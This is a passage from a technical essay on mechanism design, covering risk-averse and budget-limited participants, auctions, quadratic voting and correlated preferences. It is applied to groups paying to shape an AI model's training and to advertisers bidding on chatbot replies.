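The expected-externality mechanism has the same weakness, although it uses no lottery. In the earlier example, an honest group 1 ended up either 35 ahead or 25 behind, depending on the other groups' valuations. With wealth 30 and square-root utility, that gamble gives an average utility of 5.149, compared with 5.477 for keeping the 30, so group 1 would rather report a value of zero and keep its money.

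Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, found a general repair, which works like insurance. The mechanism makes its decisions exactly as before but replaces the payment $p_i$ with

$$p_i' = v_i(a) - \mathbf{E}[v_i(a) - p_i],$$

where $a$ is the option that the draw selects and $v_i$ is the reported valuation. In the example, the average payoff in the brackets is 5. The person pays 45 if she gets the assistant and receives 5 if she doesn't, so she gains 5 either way.

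The proof that honesty is now best has three steps:

1. For any given report, the new payment has the same average as the old one. The average payoff from every report, honest or not, is therefore unchanged.
2. An honest person receives her average payoff for certain. Because the original mechanism was truthful in expectation, no lie has a higher average.
3. A lie may leave her with a gamble. By Jensen's inequality, a risk-averse person likes that gamble no more than its average for certain, and so no more than the result of honesty.

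The designer doesn't need to know $u$. Dughmi and Peres show that the same method works for Bayesian mechanisms, where the payment must also depend on the other participants' reports. Group 1 would then pay 55 if A wins and receive 5 if B wins. However, this gives up the exact budget balance that made the expected-externality mechanism attractive. The total value of the decision varies from case to case, so if every participant has a fixed payoff, somebody else's payoff has to vary.

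The mechanism also requires money to flow both ways, which may be awkward for a developer who expects to collect fees. It must also calculate each person's average payoff. If it can only estimate the average by sampling, a small absolute error may matter a great deal to someone whose payoff is small. Dughmi and Peres show that an estimate within a small percentage of the true average would be enough for approximate honesty, but such an estimate isn't always available.

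The repair also fails for people who enjoy risk. If the person in the example reports 80 instead of 50, she pays 60 when she gets the assistant and receives 20 when she doesn't. Her true payoff is then −10 or 20, which still averages 5 but is a gamble. A risk-averse person may make the same false report if she misjudges the odds. If she thinks her chance of getting the assistant is only 30%, she expects a higher average payoff from lying, which may outweigh the risk.

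### Making honesty best for every result of the draw

A simpler payment rule avoids these problems in the example. It charges the person 40 if she gets the assistant and nothing otherwise, and the average charge is again 20. If she knew she would win the draw, she would want to report at least 40 exactly when the assistant was worth at least 40 to her, and if she knew she would lose, her report would make no difference. This makes the rule universally truthful, so honesty is best whatever her attitude to risk or her beliefs about the odds.

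| What the person who values the assistant at 50 does | Gain if the draw succeeds | Gain if it fails | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports less than 40 | 0 | 0 | 5.477 |
| Reports honestly, pays 20 before the draw | 30 | −20 | 5.454 |
| Reports honestly, with the Dughmi-Peres payment | 5 | 5 | 5.916 |
| Reports honestly, pays 40 only on success | 10 | 0 | 5.901 |

Requiring universal truthfulness can weaken a mechanism's guarantees, because it rules out some decision rules. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, study how to divide indivisible goods fairly without payments. They measure fairness by the maximin share, which is what a person could secure by sorting the goods into one bundle per person and taking the worst bundle. When two people divide $m$ goods, a universally truthful mechanism that hands out everything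 can't guarantee each of them more than a fraction of the order of $1/m$ of that share. A mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee two thirds, but without payments it can't insure anyone against a bad random outcome.

Dughmi and Peres conclude that risk aversion no longer justifies insisting on universal truthfulness. Fu, Hartline and Hoy (2013), in *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents*, add that universal truthfulness keeps bidders honest but does not guarantee good results. They consider bidders whose utility rises with money up to a limit and then stays flat. Suppose the limit is 20 and two bidders value an object at 100 and 10. A second-price auction charges the winner 10. She gains 90 in money but only 20 in utility, so her utility and the seller's revenue total 30. A price of 80 would give her the same utility and raise the total to 100.

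Risk aversion is a fair objection to any claim that a mechanism maximises welfare, including claims about VCG and the Dughmi-Peres repair. If people are risk-averse, the sum of their money values is no longer the sum of their satisfaction. Universally truthful mechanisms still keep their advantage for honest reporting, because people do best by telling the truth even if they misjudge the odds or enjoy risk.

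### Equal average payments no longer follow

Revenue equivalence fails under risk aversion, even in the standard example of two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose each bidder gets utility $x^{1/2}$ from a gain of $x$ and zero from losing. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, assume that the rival bids a fixed fraction $\beta$ of their value. A bid of $b$ then wins with probability $b/\beta$, and a bidder with value $v$ maximises

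$$\frac{b}{\beta}\,(v-b)^{1/2}.$$

The best bid satisfies $1/b = 1/\big(2(v-b)\big)$, so $b = 2v/3$. A risk-neutral bidder would bid $v/2$. Since the higher of the two values averages 2/3, risk aversion raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 4/9. In the second-price auction, bidding one's true value is still a dominant strategy, so expected revenue stays at 1/3.

Bidding more acts as insurance against losing. Suppose a rival bids half their value. If a bidder who values the object at 0.60 raises her bid from 0.30 to 0.33, her chance of winning rises from 60% to 66%, while her gain from winning falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Her average gain falls slightly, from 0.180 to 0.178, but if her utility is the square root of her gain, her average utility rises from 0.329 to 0.343. Pease and Whitmeyer attribute the effect to two conditions: winning is never worse than losing, and the cases in which a low bid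 wins are at least as good for the bidder as those in which only a high bid wins.

Fu and colleagues credit Riley and Samuelson and, separately, Holt with showing that first-price auctions earn more when all bidders share the same concave utility function. In 1984, Eric Maskin and John Riley extended this result to more general preferences and found which auction of a single object earns the most from risk-averse bidders. In the auctions they studied, a bidder's payment depends only on their own report and on whether they win, so bidders avoid the uncertainty about price that they face in a second-price auction. Bhalgat and colleagues explain that a seller can charge extra for that certainty. But to use Maskin and Riley's method, the seller must know the bidders' utility functions, because whether bidders report honestly depends on those functions.

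Higher payments don't always leave bidders worse off. Fu and colleagues cite a result by Steven Matthews about risk-averse bidders whose dislike of a given gamble doesn't change with their wealth. These bidders pay more on average in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction, but are indifferent between the two.

### Does risk aversion explain how people bid?

In laboratory experiments, people regularly bid more in first-price auctions than risk-neutral theory predicts. *Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1988) reports that 47 experiments generally support a model in which bidders differ in risk aversion. The model needs two parameters per bidder, and the experiments don't support the one-parameter version that most of the theory uses.

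Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that researchers should measure bidders' errors by the earnings they give up, rather than by how far their bids are from the prediction. In the example above, a bid of 0.33 is 10% above the risk-neutral bid but reduces the bidder's average gain by only 1%. Measuring errors by lost earnings, Harrison found the evidence too weak to reject the simple models. In a published reply of the same title, Cox, Smith and Walker rejected the premise that earnings are the more natural test and objected that Harrison had re-examined only a small part of the evidence.

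Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh (2008), in *A pure variation of risk in private-value auctions*, reduced the risk that bidders faced. Overbidding in first-price auctions fell and second-price bids did not change, as the theory predicts. Cox, Smith and Walker, in the earlier *Experimental Development of Sealed-Bid Auction Theory; Calibrating Controls for Risk Aversion*, tried to remove risk aversion altogether by rewarding bidders with lottery chances instead of money. People who want the best chance of the prize should then bid as if they were risk-neutral, but the bidders still bid too much.

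Kagel and Levin (2008), in *Auctions*, review several findings that are hard to reconcile with a stable attitude to risk:

- Isaac and James compared people's bids with their choices in another task that measures risk attitudes. Those who seemed the most cautious in the auction tended to seem the fondest of risk in the other task.
- Dorsey and Razzolini compared bids with choices between equivalent lotteries. The two matched for most values, but people with high values bid more in the auction. The gap disappeared once bidders were able to see their chances of winning.
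- Neugebauer and Selten found that only 22% of participants bid above the risk-neutral level in their first auction. Over 100 auctions, the figure was 75% for people who learned the winning bid whenever they lost, but 41% for people who learned only whether they had won.

On the other side, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey allowed for random mistakes and still estimated a degree of risk aversion close to that of square-root utility. Bids alone may not be enough to settle the matter. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker point out that a certain way of distorting probabilities produces the same first-price bids as risk aversion. For example, if a risk-neutral bidder treats a probability $P$ as $P^2$, she maximises $(v-b)P^2$. This is the square of $(v-b)^{1/2}P$, so her best bid is again $2v/3$.

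The experiments therefore support risk aversion as one cause of overbidding, but they don't measure anyone's risk aversion dependably. A developer shouldn't rely on a mechanism that has to be tuned to such measurements. The possibility that people misjudge probabilities also favours universally truthful mechanisms over the Dughmi-Peres repair.

### Which risks matter when training an AI model

A language model samples its responses at random, but this doesn't necessarily expose stakeholders to much financial risk. In Sun and colleagues' mechanism, each group pays one fee for a model that its members use many times. If each response is worth 0 or 100 to a company with equal chance, independently of the others, the average over 10,000 responses will lie between 49 and 51 about 95% of the time. Averaging does not remove the risk from errors that the model repeats in every similar case, or from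 a single response with very large consequences.

A group can write some attitudes to risk into its reward model. Suppose a hospital would give up an ordinary answer for a gamble between an excellent answer and a dangerous one only if the chance of the excellent one was at least 90%. It can score the dangerous answer at 0, the ordinary one at 0.9 and the excellent one at 1. The average score then ranks models as the hospital does. Sun and colleagues define a group's valuation as its average score, so these scores are an honest report, and the mechanism needs no further correction for risk.

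This works only if the hospital's concern about answers is separate from its concern about money. Suppose instead that each answer earns a company 0, 20 or 50, and that the company has wealth 30 and square-root utility. If earning 0 scores zero and earning 50 scores one, earning 20 should score 0.46 with no fee and 0.51 with a fee of 20. The fee depends on other groups' reports, so the company can't know the right score when it submits its own. A company whose dislike of a gamble doesn't vary with its wealth could report, for each possible model, the certain sum it considers equally good. VCG would be truthful with those sums, but a reward model that scores one response at a time can't generally represent them.

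Advertisers who pay for influence over a single reply face a more direct risk. Suppose MOSAIC has two equally likely candidate replies and a penalty weight of 50, and the only advertiser values one reply at 50 and the other at zero. The auction raises the chance of the preferred reply to 73% and charges the advertiser 5.5 whichever reply it draws. The Dughmi-Peres repair is feasible here because Soumalias and colleagues give an exact formula for an advertiser's average payoff, which is 31.0 in this example. Under the repair, the advertiser would pay 19.0 for the preferred reply and receive 31.0 if the other one appeared, so its payoff would be 31.0 either way.

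A different way of making the same draw avoids paying advertisers. The auction can set a random bonus for each candidate before any reports are read, and add it to the candidate's total on top of MOSAIC's usual correction. It then picks the candidate with the highest total and charges VCG payments. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution scaled by the penalty weight, this reproduces MOSAIC's odds and average charges exactly. For any given set of bonuses, the rule is VCG with a fixed amount added to each candidate's total, so it is universally truthful. In the example, the advertiser pays nothing in 77% of draws. In the other 23%, its report changes the result in its favour, and it pays between 0 and 50.

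Noise in the scores used for training threatens honesty less. Sun and colleagues show that the average gain from lying is at most $2w\varepsilon$. The same reasoning holds for each set of errors separately, as long as a group's report doesn't affect the errors in other groups' scores. The group then faces fixed prices, and errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in its own scores can leave it at most $2w\varepsilon$ worse off than the best option at those prices. A risk-averse group therefore can't gain more from a lie than from receiving $2w\varepsilon$ for certain.

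Errors in estimating the fee can discourage groups from taking part. An error in the extra training run used to calculate a group's fee changes the fee by the same amount whatever the group reports, so honest reporting is still best, but the group may prefer to stay out. For example, a group might have wealth 30, square-root utility and an average gain of 5, with a fee that may be 25 too high or 25 too low. It then faces the same gamble as before, between a final wealth of 60 and 10, and does better to decline.

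Estimating fees without the extra training runs is much riskier. Wilkens and Sivan (2010) show in *Single-Call Mechanisms* how to get VCG payments that are correct on average from a single run. The mechanism ignores each participant with a small probability $\gamma$. An included participant receives the total value that the others get from the decision, while an ignored one pays $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ times that total.

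If $\gamma$ is 1%, group 2 from the first example, which owed a VCG payment of 30 for option B, receives 30 in 99% of cases and pays 5,940 in the rest, leaving aside the small chance that the mechanism also ignores another group. Its average payment is 29.7, close to the VCG payment, but few groups would accept such a gamble over an option worth 40 to them. Wilkens and Sivan prove that no other single-run method of this kind can have a smaller maximum payment or less variation without being more likely to alter the decision. Insurance would help little, because the provider would need to know each group's average payoff, and finding it would require the training runs that the method was meant to avoid.

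*Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* describes a related method by Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins that applies when a single number sums up each participant's valuation.

In this 2013 paper's version, a winner normally pays their whole bid, but with a small probability $\delta$ they instead receive up to $1/\delta - 1$ times the bid. Nearly all of the benefit of taking part comes from this rare, large payment, which a risk-averse participant values at much less than its average value.

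Mechanisms that reward people with influence can have a similar problem. Under Hao and Duan's rule, a labeller who believes a response has a 60% chance of being better maximises her expected weight by reporting 60%. But if she has square-root utility over her weight, answers one question, and faces the largest possible adjustment ($\alpha = 1$), her best report is about 57.5%. Reporting closer to 50% benefits her because it makes her weight depend less on which response proves better.

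## Budget limits and unequal wealth

VCG stays truthful when people dislike risk, but not when they run short of money. Under a hard budget $b_i$, a person gets the usual payoff, $v_i(a)-p_i$, as long as $p_i \le b_i$, and any larger payment is ruinous. Under a soft budget, the person can pay more, but each further unit is harder to give up, either because they must borrow at interest or because money matters more to them as it runs out. *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) notes that firms' budgets often don't reflect a real shortage of cash and may serve to control risk or simplify administration. So even a department of a rich hospital can have a hard budget.

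### When the bill exceeds the budget

In the first example, group 1 valued assistant A at 60, while groups 2 and 3 valued B at 40 and 30. VCG picked B and charged group 2 a fee of 30. Now suppose group 2 has a hard budget of 25. If it reports its true value, it can't pay the fee. Any report below 30 avoids the fee but makes A win, although B is worth 70 in total and A only 60.

The developer can easily restore truthfulness here by asking each group for the most it is willing and able to pay for its preferred assistant, which is 25 for group 2. With only two options, this number determines what the group would choose at any price. VCG never charges a group more than it reported, so an honest answer is a dominant strategy. *Auctions with Budget-Constrained Buyers* (Che and Gale, 1994) makes the same point about second-price auctions, where it is best to bid the lower of one's value and one's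 wealth. But A still wins, so the budget makes the decision inefficient even though every group answers honestly.

A soft budget does less harm. If group 2 has 25 in cash and can borrow at 20% interest, it can justify paying up to 37.5 for B, because the borrowed 12.5 costs 15 to repay. B then wins by 67.5 to 60. Only an interest rate above 200% would change the decision.

With three or more options, a hard budget also stops the mechanism from being truthful. Suppose a group values a permissive assistant at 100, a moderate one at 60 and a cautious one at zero, and has a budget of 50. The other groups' reports set the prices it faces. The table shows two possible sets of prices and what happens if the group reports its true values or caps them at its budget.

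| Report for permissive, moderate and cautious | Prices of 45, 25 and 0 | Prices of 60, 45 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True values: 100, 60, 0 | Permissive wins, gain of 55 | Permissive wins, bill of 60 is ruinous |
| Capped values: 50, 50, 0 | Moderate wins, gain of 35 | Moderate wins, gain of 15 |

No other report gets the group its best affordable option at both sets of prices. The group must score the permissive assistant at least 20 above the moderate one at the first set of prices, but at most 15 above it at the second. It therefore has to guess the prices before it reports. Mu'alem (2014), in *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets*, credits Ausubel and Milgrom with showing in 2002 that VCG no longer has a dominant strategy when budgets are limited.

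If the group can borrow instead, lying can gain it no more than the interest it would owe after reporting truthfully. When the group reports its true values without adjusting for interest, VCG gives it the option that is best for it before interest, so a lie can help only by reducing the interest it owes.

### Where VCG-like rules stop

A mechanism that also asks about budgets is unlikely to keep people honest, because the dictatorship theorem of Ma and colleagues allows satisfaction to fall with payment in any continuous way.

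The proof uses the price lists that the two participants, Ann and Ben, set for each other. As before, the winning option must be the best one on both lists.

1. By assumption, a favourite that Ann and Ben share wins at no charge. Ann's list depends only on Ben's report, so it must always offer her Ben's favourite for free, and his list must offer him hers.
2. Suppose Ann ranks the options A, B, C, and her report makes Ben pay something for B while leaving C available to him at some price. Ben might rank them B, C, A but hate paying for B so much that he prefers C at these prices. Ann can have B for free, so she will never choose C. No option is then best for both.
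3. Ann's report must therefore either give Ben her second choice for free or put everything except her top two out of his reach. The same is true of Ben's report.
4. The two of them can't always shut out all but their top two, because the one option left might be one that somebody refuses to pay for. So at least one possible report gives the other person a second choice for free. Ma and colleagues show that this other person must then be a dictator, first for that option and then for all of them.

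VCG avoids the problem in step 2 when utility is quasi-linear. It charges Ben at least as much for C as for B, because Ann prefers B. If a unit of money matters equally to Ben whichever option wins, he will never prefer C to B.

Quasi-linear utility is sufficient for VCG but not necessary. VCG only requires that the extra amount a person would pay for one option over another stays the same however much the cheaper option costs. Ma and colleagues call such preferences parallel. The developer can then ask each person how much they would pay to get each option instead of getting their least-preferred one for free, and apply VCG to the answers. With only two options, preferences are parallel whenever utility falls continuously as payment rises.

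The risk-averse people of the previous section have parallel preferences. Their satisfaction depends on $w+v_i-p_i$, so they would pay up to 40 more for an option worth 40 more to them, whatever their wealth. Wealth can change how much more people would pay for one option than another when they value the options for reasons other than money. Suppose a user with 100 in savings gets 4, 2 and 0 points of satisfaction from three assistants, plus the square root of the money she has left. If the second assistant is free, she would pay up to 36 for the first. If the second costs 36, she would pay up to 64 for the first, which is only 28 more, so her preferences aren't parallel.

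Hard budgets also fail the test. The group with a budget of 50 would pay 40 more for the permissive assistant if the moderate one were free, but only 20 more if the moderate one cost 30, and nothing more if it cost 50. The theorems don't strictly cover this case, because they assume that satisfaction falls continuously as the payment rises, and a hard limit makes it drop all at once. But replacing the limit with a very steep penalty just above 50 satisfies the assumption and leaves the preferences just as far from parallel.

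*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) extends the impossibility to any number of participants. Suppose there are three or more options, each participant may have any quasi-linear valuation, and all of them, with at most one exception, may also have at least one non-parallel type of preference. A truthful mechanism must then be a dictatorship at fixed prices if it uses no randomness, lets every option win in some case, never pays participants, and never leaves an honest participant worse off than if they got their least-preferred option for free.

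If the developer is sure that at least two participants have parallel preferences, it can run VCG among them and ignore everyone else. In practice, this could mean listening only to stakeholders with plenty of money.

The developer can also get around hard budgets by paying people. Dobzinski and colleagues mention a version of VCG in which participants don't need any money of their own, because each one receives the total value that the others get from the decision. In the three-group example, the developer would pay 70 to group 1, 30 to group 2 and 40 to group 3, a total of 140 to choose an assistant worth 70.

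### What auctions can recover

Auction theorists have studied an easier problem, in which a seller has several identical units, such as advertising slots, and each bidder values every unit equally and has a hard budget. They usually aim for a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning that no one, including the seller, could be made better off without making someone else worse off. This is a weaker goal than maximizing total value. In the three-group example, choosing A is Pareto optimal because groups 2 and 3 could raise at most 55 to compensate group 1 for losing 60.

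Dobzinski and colleagues show that if the auctioneer knows the budgets, Lawrence Ausubel's clinching auction is truthful and Pareto optimal. The price per unit rises from zero, and each bidder demands as many units as their remaining budget can buy, until the price passes their value for a unit. Whenever a bidder's rivals together demand fewer units than are left, that bidder "clinches" (buys) the difference at the current price.

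Suppose three bidders with budgets of 100, 190 and 100 compete for three units. The first two value a unit very highly, and the third values it at 100. Just above a price of 50, bidders 1 and 3 can afford only one unit each, which leaves one for bidder 2 to clinch at 50. At a price of 100, bidder 2 buys another with the 140 it has left, and bidder 1 spends its whole budget on the last. Bidders can't gain by lying about their values, because a reported value determines only when a bidder drops out, and each bidder wants to keep buying until the price reaches its true value.

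If budgets are private, however, bidders can gain by overstating them. Suppose two bidders with budgets of 100 and 149 compete for two units that both value very highly. Bidder 2 clinches the first unit for 50 and has 99 left, so bidder 1 pays 99 for the second. If bidder 1 claims a budget of 110, bidder 2 pays 55 for the first unit and has 94 left, so bidder 1 pays 94 instead of 99.

Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no other rule fixes this. With two bidders and known budgets, the clinching auction is essentially the only auction that uses no randomness, is truthful and Pareto optimal, never charges bidders more than their value and doesn't lose money. An auction with these properties for private budgets would also have them for known ones, so it would have to be the clinching auction, which bidders can manipulate when budgets are private. The result requires at least two units, because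 with one unit the seller can run a second-price auction in which each bidder reports the lower of their value and budget. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues also found, in *Multi-unit Auctions with Budget-constrained Bidders*, that under standard assumptions no non-trivial truthful auction with private budgets sells every unit.

In *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions*, Bhattacharya, Conitzer and colleagues (2009) prove that bidders in the clinching auction cannot gain by understating their budgets if the good is infinitely divisible. The auctioneer then only needs to deter overstatement, and can do this by randomizing payments. For example, a bidder who reports a budget of 100 and owes 25 pays 100 with a probability of 25%, and otherwise pays nothing. The average payment is unchanged, but anyone who overstates their budget and wins something risks being charged more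 than they can pay.

This makes the auction truthful in expectation only, and it exposes honest bidders to a gamble that risk-averse people would avoid. It also relies on hard budgets, since a bidder who could cover the excess with a cheap loan might still overstate. Requiring proof of funds, such as a bank statement, prevents overstatement whether or not bidders can borrow, and it needs no lottery. But if the units can't be divided, proof of funds is not enough, because bidders may gain by understating. Suppose three bidders with budgets of 6, 5 and 4 compete for four units, which each bidder values at 3 apiece. The bidder with a budget of 4 gains nothing by reporting it honestly but gets a unit for about 2.83 by claiming a budget of 3. For this case, Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest a lottery in which one bidder wins all the units.

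A designer who knows how values and budgets are distributed can also settle for an approximate optimum. In *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents* (2011), Bhattacharya and colleagues use this knowledge to guarantee at least 17% of the best achievable average revenue or welfare, while making honesty a dominant strategy.

These repairs are of limited use for choosing an AI model. In *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets*, Fiat, Leonardi and colleagues (2011) adapted the clinching auction to items that differ, but they assume that the auctioneer knows which items each bidder wants and that the bidder values all those items equally. They also prove that if bidders may hold any private valuations, no truthful auction is Pareto optimal, even when budgets are public. Groups that score thousands of possible AI responses have valuations at least as varied as those in this proof.

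### Budgets also change what a seller earns

Budget limits also break revenue equivalence. Che and Gale considered bidders who agree on an object's value but differ in wealth. Suppose the object is worth 2 to each of two bidders, whose budgets are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Both bid everything they have in either a first-price or a second-price auction, so the richer one always wins. The seller earns the larger budget in the first-price auction, which averages 2/3, and the smaller budget in the second-price auction, which averages 1/3. Without budget limits, the seller would earn 2 in either auction.

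A bidder's budget limits their bid, but the winner of a second-price auction pays less than they bid. A bidder who could afford the final price may therefore lose because they lack the money to back a higher bid. A lottery can raise even more than a first-price auction because the losers also pay. If each bidder pays all their wealth for a proportional chance of winning, the seller earns 1 on average.

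*Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (Che and Gale, 1998) studies bidders who differ in both their values and their budgets. When bidders cannot spend more than their budgets, first-price auctions yield more revenue and more total surplus than second-price auctions, and they still yield more revenue if bidders can borrow. A truthful auction can thus produce worse decisions than one in which everyone bids strategically. Mu'alem found that a weaker form of payment equivalence holds under certain conditions. Two truthful payment rules for the same decisions may then differ by a separate constant for each budget level, instead of a single constant.

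Easy credit can worsen auction outcomes if bidders can go bankrupt. *High Bids and Broke Winners* (Zheng, 2001) predicts that when the borrowing rate is below a threshold, the bidder with the smallest budget wins and is also the most likely to default. Such a bidder has little of its own money to lose.

### Money measures wealth as well as intensity

Even if everyone could pay and told the truth, there would be an ethical objection to adding up people's values in money, because what someone would pay for an option depends on how rich they are as well as how strongly they want it.

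Suppose that each person's satisfaction from money equals the square root of the amount they have, and that they get 1 extra point of satisfaction if their preferred assistant wins. Someone with 100 would pay up to 19 for this, because that would leave them with 81, whose square root is 9 instead of 10. Someone with 10,000 would pay up to 199. If ten people with 100 each prefer A and one person with 10,000 prefers B, VCG picks B by 199 to 190. Total satisfaction would be higher with A, since ten people would gain a point instead of one person.

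The winner in this case couldn't compensate the losers, as defenders of willingness to pay sometimes reply that winners could. Each of the ten would need 21 to be as satisfied as they would have been with A, or 210 in total, and the rich person would pay at most 199. The objection to willingness to pay assumes that one person's satisfaction is comparable with another's, but so does any claim that a mechanism maximises welfare.

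Sun and colleagues put everyone's scores on a common scale, which stops rich groups from openly outbidding others. However, the fees then deter lying only if a point of score is worth the same amount of money to every group. In the earlier example with responses X and Y, a lie raised group 1's value by 11.6 points and its fee by 17.1. If group 1 is rich enough to value a point at 2 units of money, the lie is worth 23.2 to it, which is more than the extra fee.

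### Equal voting credits

Some reformers would replace money with an equal number of credits for each person. The best-known scheme is quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes is the square of their number. In the version that RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* describes, one vote on an issue costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine. Quadratic voting originally used real money, and Posner and Stephanopoulos proposed such credits in 2017 to remove the influence of wealth.

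The argument for the square comes from the money version. Suppose a voter would gain $v$ if her side won, and believes that each extra vote raises its chance of winning by $q$. Buying $x$ votes then brings an expected net gain of

$$qvx - x^2,$$

which is largest at $x = qv/2$. If everyone has the same $q$, people buy votes in proportion to their values, and the side with the higher total value wins. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, state that no other cost function has this property. They also show that voters don't all have the same $q$ in equilibrium, so a more difficult proof is necessary. It shows that the result approaches efficiency as the number of voters grows.

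That is a much weaker guarantee than VCG's, because the right number of votes depends on beliefs about everyone else. A voter with 60 at stake should buy three votes if $q$ is 0.1, and six if it is 0.2. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that real voters in large elections would make this calculation. In their example, a voter has \$10,000 at stake and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. If votes cost their square in dollars, she should buy 0.005 votes. Someone who just spends a dollar gets one vote, 200 times as many, so a modest share of such people would outweigh everyone who calculates. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that the results might then resemble those of one person, one vote.

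Voters have no reason to save credits that have no outside use, whereas money they don't spend on votes can buy other things. If each of the three groups gets 100 credits for a single choice between A and B, each will spend all of them. B wins by two groups to one, as it would in a majority vote, even if group 1 values A at 6,000. The same happens if VCG charges its fees in credits. Majority vote is truthful with two options, so the groups still vote honestly, but without money the mechanism no longer measures how strongly they care.

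Intensity matters again when people spread their credits over several issues, because a credit spent on one is unavailable for the others. People do best by buying votes on each issue in proportion to $qv$. A group with 100 credits that values two issues at 60 and 80, and expects both votes to be equally close, casts 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second. It would cast the same votes if it valued them at 600 and 800. Votes can therefore show which issue matters more to a group, but not whether the group cares more than others do. This prevents the rich from outspending the poor, but it also gives someone who barely cares about any of the issues as much influence as someone whose livelihood depends on them.

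Beliefs about which votes will matter still distort voting. If the group thinks a vote is only half as likely to matter on the second issue as on the first, its best choice is to cast about 8.3 votes on the first and 5.5 on the second, even though it values the second more. Separate majority votes on each issue would be truthful if people's preferences on one issue don't depend on the others. Voting with credits loses that guarantee but provides some information about how strongly people feel. The square-root rule also gives more votes to anyone who can spread credits over fake accounts.

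With three or more options on one ballot, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of quadratic voting in which people can vote for or against each option, and proves that voters can gain by rating another option above their favourite. For example, a group that prefers the permissive assistant but expects a close contest between the moderate and the cautious one might gain by spending 98 of its 100 credits on seven votes for the moderate one and seven against the cautious one.

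Georgescu and colleagues argue that the good properties of the money version carry over to credits in large groups. They rely on a finding by Eguia and colleagues that each person spends less as the number of voters grows, so any budget eventually suffices. But voters spend little in the money version because money has other uses. Georgescu and colleagues' definition of the credit version leaves out the cost of spending, so a voter has no reason to save.

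A developer could give credits some lasting value by letting people carry them over to later decisions. If there were many small decisions, each credit would be worth roughly the same to its owner whenever they spent it, and VCG with fees in credits would be close to truthful. But a credit's value would depend on what its owner expected future decisions to be about, and people who expected few decisions to affect them would still have little reason to save.

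## Correlated preferences and shared information

After news reports that a chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, many groups may want a more cautious assistant. Their valuations are then correlated, so one group's valuation helps predict the others'. The valuations are still private if no group would change its own after learning everything the others know. They are interdependent if, say, one hospital would change its valuation after reading another hospital's incident records. VCG stays truthful when valuations are private, however strongly correlated they are, but not when they are interdependent.

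### Private values that move together

Neither VCG's truthfulness nor payment equivalence depends on how likely the others' reports are, so both hold when preferences are correlated. Hellwig (2021) points out in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* that correlation also makes it worth asking a large population. If a million users' valuations are independent draws from a known distribution, their average is almost certain in advance, so a developer who picks the better option without asking anyone will lose little. A shared shock, such as a scandal, makes the average itself uncertain.

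The expected-externality mechanism is more fragile, because its payments depend on beliefs. In the earlier example, group 1 valued A at 60 and thought the others' total value for B was equally likely to be 50 or 70. An honest report cost it 25 and won A half the time. Now suppose opinion is polarised, so a group that values A at 60 thinks there is a 70% chance that the others' total is 70. A then wins only 30% of the time, which is worth 18 on average, but an honest report still costs 25, so group 1 does better by reporting zero.

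Recalculating the payments with the beliefs that go with each report can also fail. Suppose instead that tastes are positively correlated, and that the others' total value for B is either 50 or 70. A group that values A at 60 thinks there is a 70% chance that the total is 50, and a group that values A at zero thinks there is a 70% chance that it is 70. If group 1 honestly reports 60, it gets 42 on average from A and is paid 21, the average value that the others get from B, for a total of 63. If it reports zero, B always wins and the developer pays it 64, because a group that values A at zero would expect the others to value B more, so group 1 gains 1 by lying.

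d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2003), in *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives*, prove that with three or more participants, some mechanism with a balanced budget makes honesty best on average under nearly all possible beliefs. With only two, strong correlation can make this impossible for efficient decisions, as the same economists had shown in *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms*. But the payments must fit the beliefs. Hellwig proves that with more than two participants, no mechanism that treats everyone alike can make efficient decisions, balance its budget and keep people honest whatever the distribution of valuations. The imbalance becomes small when there are many participants, so a developer with a large user base loses little by choosing VCG.

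### Bets on other people's reports

If people's types are correlated, a developer can make them bet on each other's reports. Suppose each person is either cautious or permissive, and another person shares your type with probability 0.6. The developer pays you 2 if your report matches the other person's and charges you 3 if it doesn't. If the other person is honest, you break even on average by reporting honestly, since $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0$. If you lie, your report matches only 40% of the time, and you lose $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1$ on average.

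In general, if the probability of sharing a type is $q$, a bet that costs an honest person nothing and a liar 1 pays

$$\frac{1-q}{2q-1} \text{ for a match, and charges } \frac{q}{2q-1} \text{ otherwise.}$$

As $q$ approaches one half, both amounts grow without limit. At $q = 0.51$, the same deterrent of 1 requires a bet of +24.5 or −25.5. If a group could gain up to 100 by lying, the stakes must be a hundred times larger, which means +200 or −300 at $q = 0.6$ and +2,450 or −2,550 at $q = 0.51$.

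d'Aspremont and colleagues use this multiplication to show how much such bets can do. Once the stakes outweigh anything that people could gain from changing the decision, they will report honestly under any decision rule. A developer could then maximise the welfare of the worst-off group, which Roberts' theorem rules out for dominant-strategy mechanisms when people may hold any valuations. It could equally carry out a rule that all the participants dislike. The developer needs to know people's beliefs about each other, but about their valuations it needs to know only the most that anyone would pay to change the decision.

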